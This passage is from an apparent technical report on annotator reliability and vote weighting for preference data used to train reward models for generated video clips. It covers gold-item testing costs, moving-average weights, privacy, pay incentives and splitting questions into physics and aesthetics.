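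The 18.6% figure shows that filtering changes verdicts, but not whether it improves them. The more consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points higher than the rest. This may partly reflect the scale, because someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to vary. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether weighting by consistency improves a reward model. They found that annotators' personal characteristics explained little of the inconsistency, so developers would have to measure it directly. To limit the cost, Ghafouri and colleagues suggest asking annotators to rerate only a small share of the items.

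### What it costs to measure reliability

If an annotator's true reliability is p, the 95% margin of error after n gold items is approximately

±1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n)

For a reliability of 0.8, this gives:

| Known-answer judgements per annotator | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| 12.6 | ±0.22 |
| 50 | ±0.11 |
| 100 | ±0.08 |
| 246 | ±0.05 |

PhyGround's annotators rated about 13 clips each. Even if the right answer for every clip were known, 13 ratings would only be enough to estimate a person's reliability to within about ±0.22. An annotator with a true reliability of 0.8 should have a voting weight of 1.39, but an estimate at the bottom of that range would give a weight of 0.32, and one at the top would give an infinite weight. Narrowing the margin to ±0.05 would take about 20 times as many judgements per person.

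Developers often don't need that much precision. To tell an expert who is right 90% of the time from a novice who is right 60% of the time, they could use 30 gold items and a pass mark of 23. About 4% of such novices would pass, and fewer than 1% of such experts would fail.

Testing annotators is worthwhile only if it improves training more than collecting the same number of ordinary votes would. As a rule of thumb, a vote with accuracy p is worth about (2p − 1)² error-free labels. Random errors multiply the strength of the pattern in the votes by 2p − 1, and the number of votes needed to detect a pattern is inversely proportional to the square of its strength. An expert's vote at 90% accuracy is therefore worth 0.64 of an error-free label and a novice's at 60% is worth 0.04, so one expert vote is worth 16 novice votes.

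Suppose 30 such experts and 30 such novices each make 200 judgements about which cup falls correctly, 12,000 in total. The table compares four ways to use these judgements, assuming that errors are independent and that the gold items correctly separate experts from novices.

| Use of the 12,000 judgements | Worth in error-free labels |
|---|---|
| 4,000 pairs with three votes each, majority label | 1,890 |
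| 12,000 pairs with one vote each, equal weights | 3,000 |
| 30 gold items per person, then 10,200 pairs with one vote each, weighted | 3,470 |
| 12,000 pairs with one vote each, weights already known | 4,080 |

Having several annotators vote on the same pair does worst, because it raises the accuracy of each label from 75% to 84% but leaves the model only a third as many pairs to train on. Spreading votes over many pairs also worked better in Chen and colleagues' simulation of Crowd-BT. Some overlap is useful, though, because without it developers can't tell how much people disagree about the same clip.

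Testing people on gold items is worthwhile here because each person makes 200 judgements. With the same mix of skills, a 30-item test is worthwhile only for people who make more than about 113. MultiPref's average of 184 is above that threshold, and PhyGround's 13 is far below it. If everyone were equally skilled, the test would add nothing, which fits REALM's result with similarly skilled raters.

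Neither overlapping votes nor more pairs correct misconceptions that annotators share, so developers need gold items that include misleading cases. To estimate reliability separately for three kinds of physical error, they need about 90 gold items per annotator instead of 30.

### New annotators, changing skills, privacy and pay

New annotators have no history, so their first weights depend on assumptions. Cao and colleagues start everyone at 0.9 and update the estimate with a moving average, in which the annotator's votes in the latest batch of training data count for 10%. After 13 updates, the starting value still makes up a quarter of the estimate, so the weight of someone who rated only 13 clips would depend heavily on a number the developers chose.

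Annotators' skills also change as they learn to spot common faults or get tired. A moving average can follow these changes because it gives older votes less weight, but this makes it less precise. If each update uses one judgement with a known answer, Cao and colleagues' setting for the average is about as precise as a test with 19 such items, or ±0.18 at a reliability of 0.8. REALM gives each person a fixed value. An annotator who improves from 60% to 90% halfway through would average 75%, which overrates the early votes and underrates the later ones.

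To build a history for each annotator, developers have to link that person's votes over time. Ghiasvand and colleagues note that REALM requires all labels and annotator identities to be in one place, while in practice projects often collect labels from several organisations that have to protect privacy. Replacing names with random identifiers helps, but on a small panel, someone's specialism and working hours may be enough to identify them.

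Annotators may also change how they vote if their pay depends on their estimated reliability. An expert in the 100-clip example could raise their estimated reliability from 0.60 to 1.00 by copying the novices. Cai and Li suggest rewarding attentive users with points or badges, but under their method, users could earn these by choosing whichever answer seems to come from the stronger model. Paying for correct answers to gold items gives people a better reason to be accurate, as long as they can't tell which items are gold.

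### Cheaper alternatives to individual weights

When annotators differ only in how they use a rating scale, developers can ask them to compare items instead of modelling each person. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) tests ratings and pairwise comparisons on judgements of aesthetics. Annotators' average ratings ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and the share of their ratings at either end of the scale ranged from 10% to 81%. They agreed more closely on the order of the items when they compared pairs. But comparisons don't remove differences in what people notice or value.

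If the important differences are between groups with different training, developers can give everyone in a group the same weight, which takes far less data than estimating a weight for each person. For example, if 35 experts, as many as PhyGround had, each answer 13 gold items, their average reliability is 0.8, and individuals typically differ from it by 0.1, the margin of error for the group's average is about ±0.05. Estimating one person's reliability that precisely would take 246 gold items.

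Group weights ignore differences within each group, but this can do little harm. In the 12,000-judgement example, knowing who was an expert raised the value of an average vote from 0.25 to 0.34. If annotators' reliabilities also differed by about 0.1 within each group, perfect individual weights would raise it only to 0.38. With group weights, giving everyone a 30-item test would be worthwhile only for people who made more than 285 judgements, and only if the test measured reliability perfectly. The main danger is choosing the wrong groups, so developers should measure each group's accuracy on each kind of question.

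Neither individual nor group weights solve the problem that the question "Which clip is better?" combines physics and taste. Developers can instead ask separate questions, send them to different people and train two scores:

R(x) = w_physics r_physics(x) + w_aesthetics r_aesthetics(x)

People with training in mechanics judge whether the cup falls correctly, and the intended audience judges which clip looks better. The developers then choose how much weight to give each judgment for each use. In Han and colleagues' work, by contrast, the same art experts provided all the separate labels.

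In the example with 60 annotators, the 30 experts could judge physics 6,000 times, equivalent to about 3,840 error-free labels. Testing everyone and weighting their votes gives only 3,470 and requires estimates of reliability. The novices' 6,000 votes on physics would have added only 240, so the novices could judge the clips' appearance instead. If the intended audience is professional film-makers, people with film training should judge appearance.

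Asking separate questions also takes extra work, because someone still has to watch the clip for each question and developers need to know which faults require an expert. Viewers may also mark down a clip's appearance because the motion looks odd, in which case the combined score would count the same fault twice. Developers can reduce this by having people judge light and framing from still frames, but they would need a separate question for qualities that depend on movement, such as camera work.
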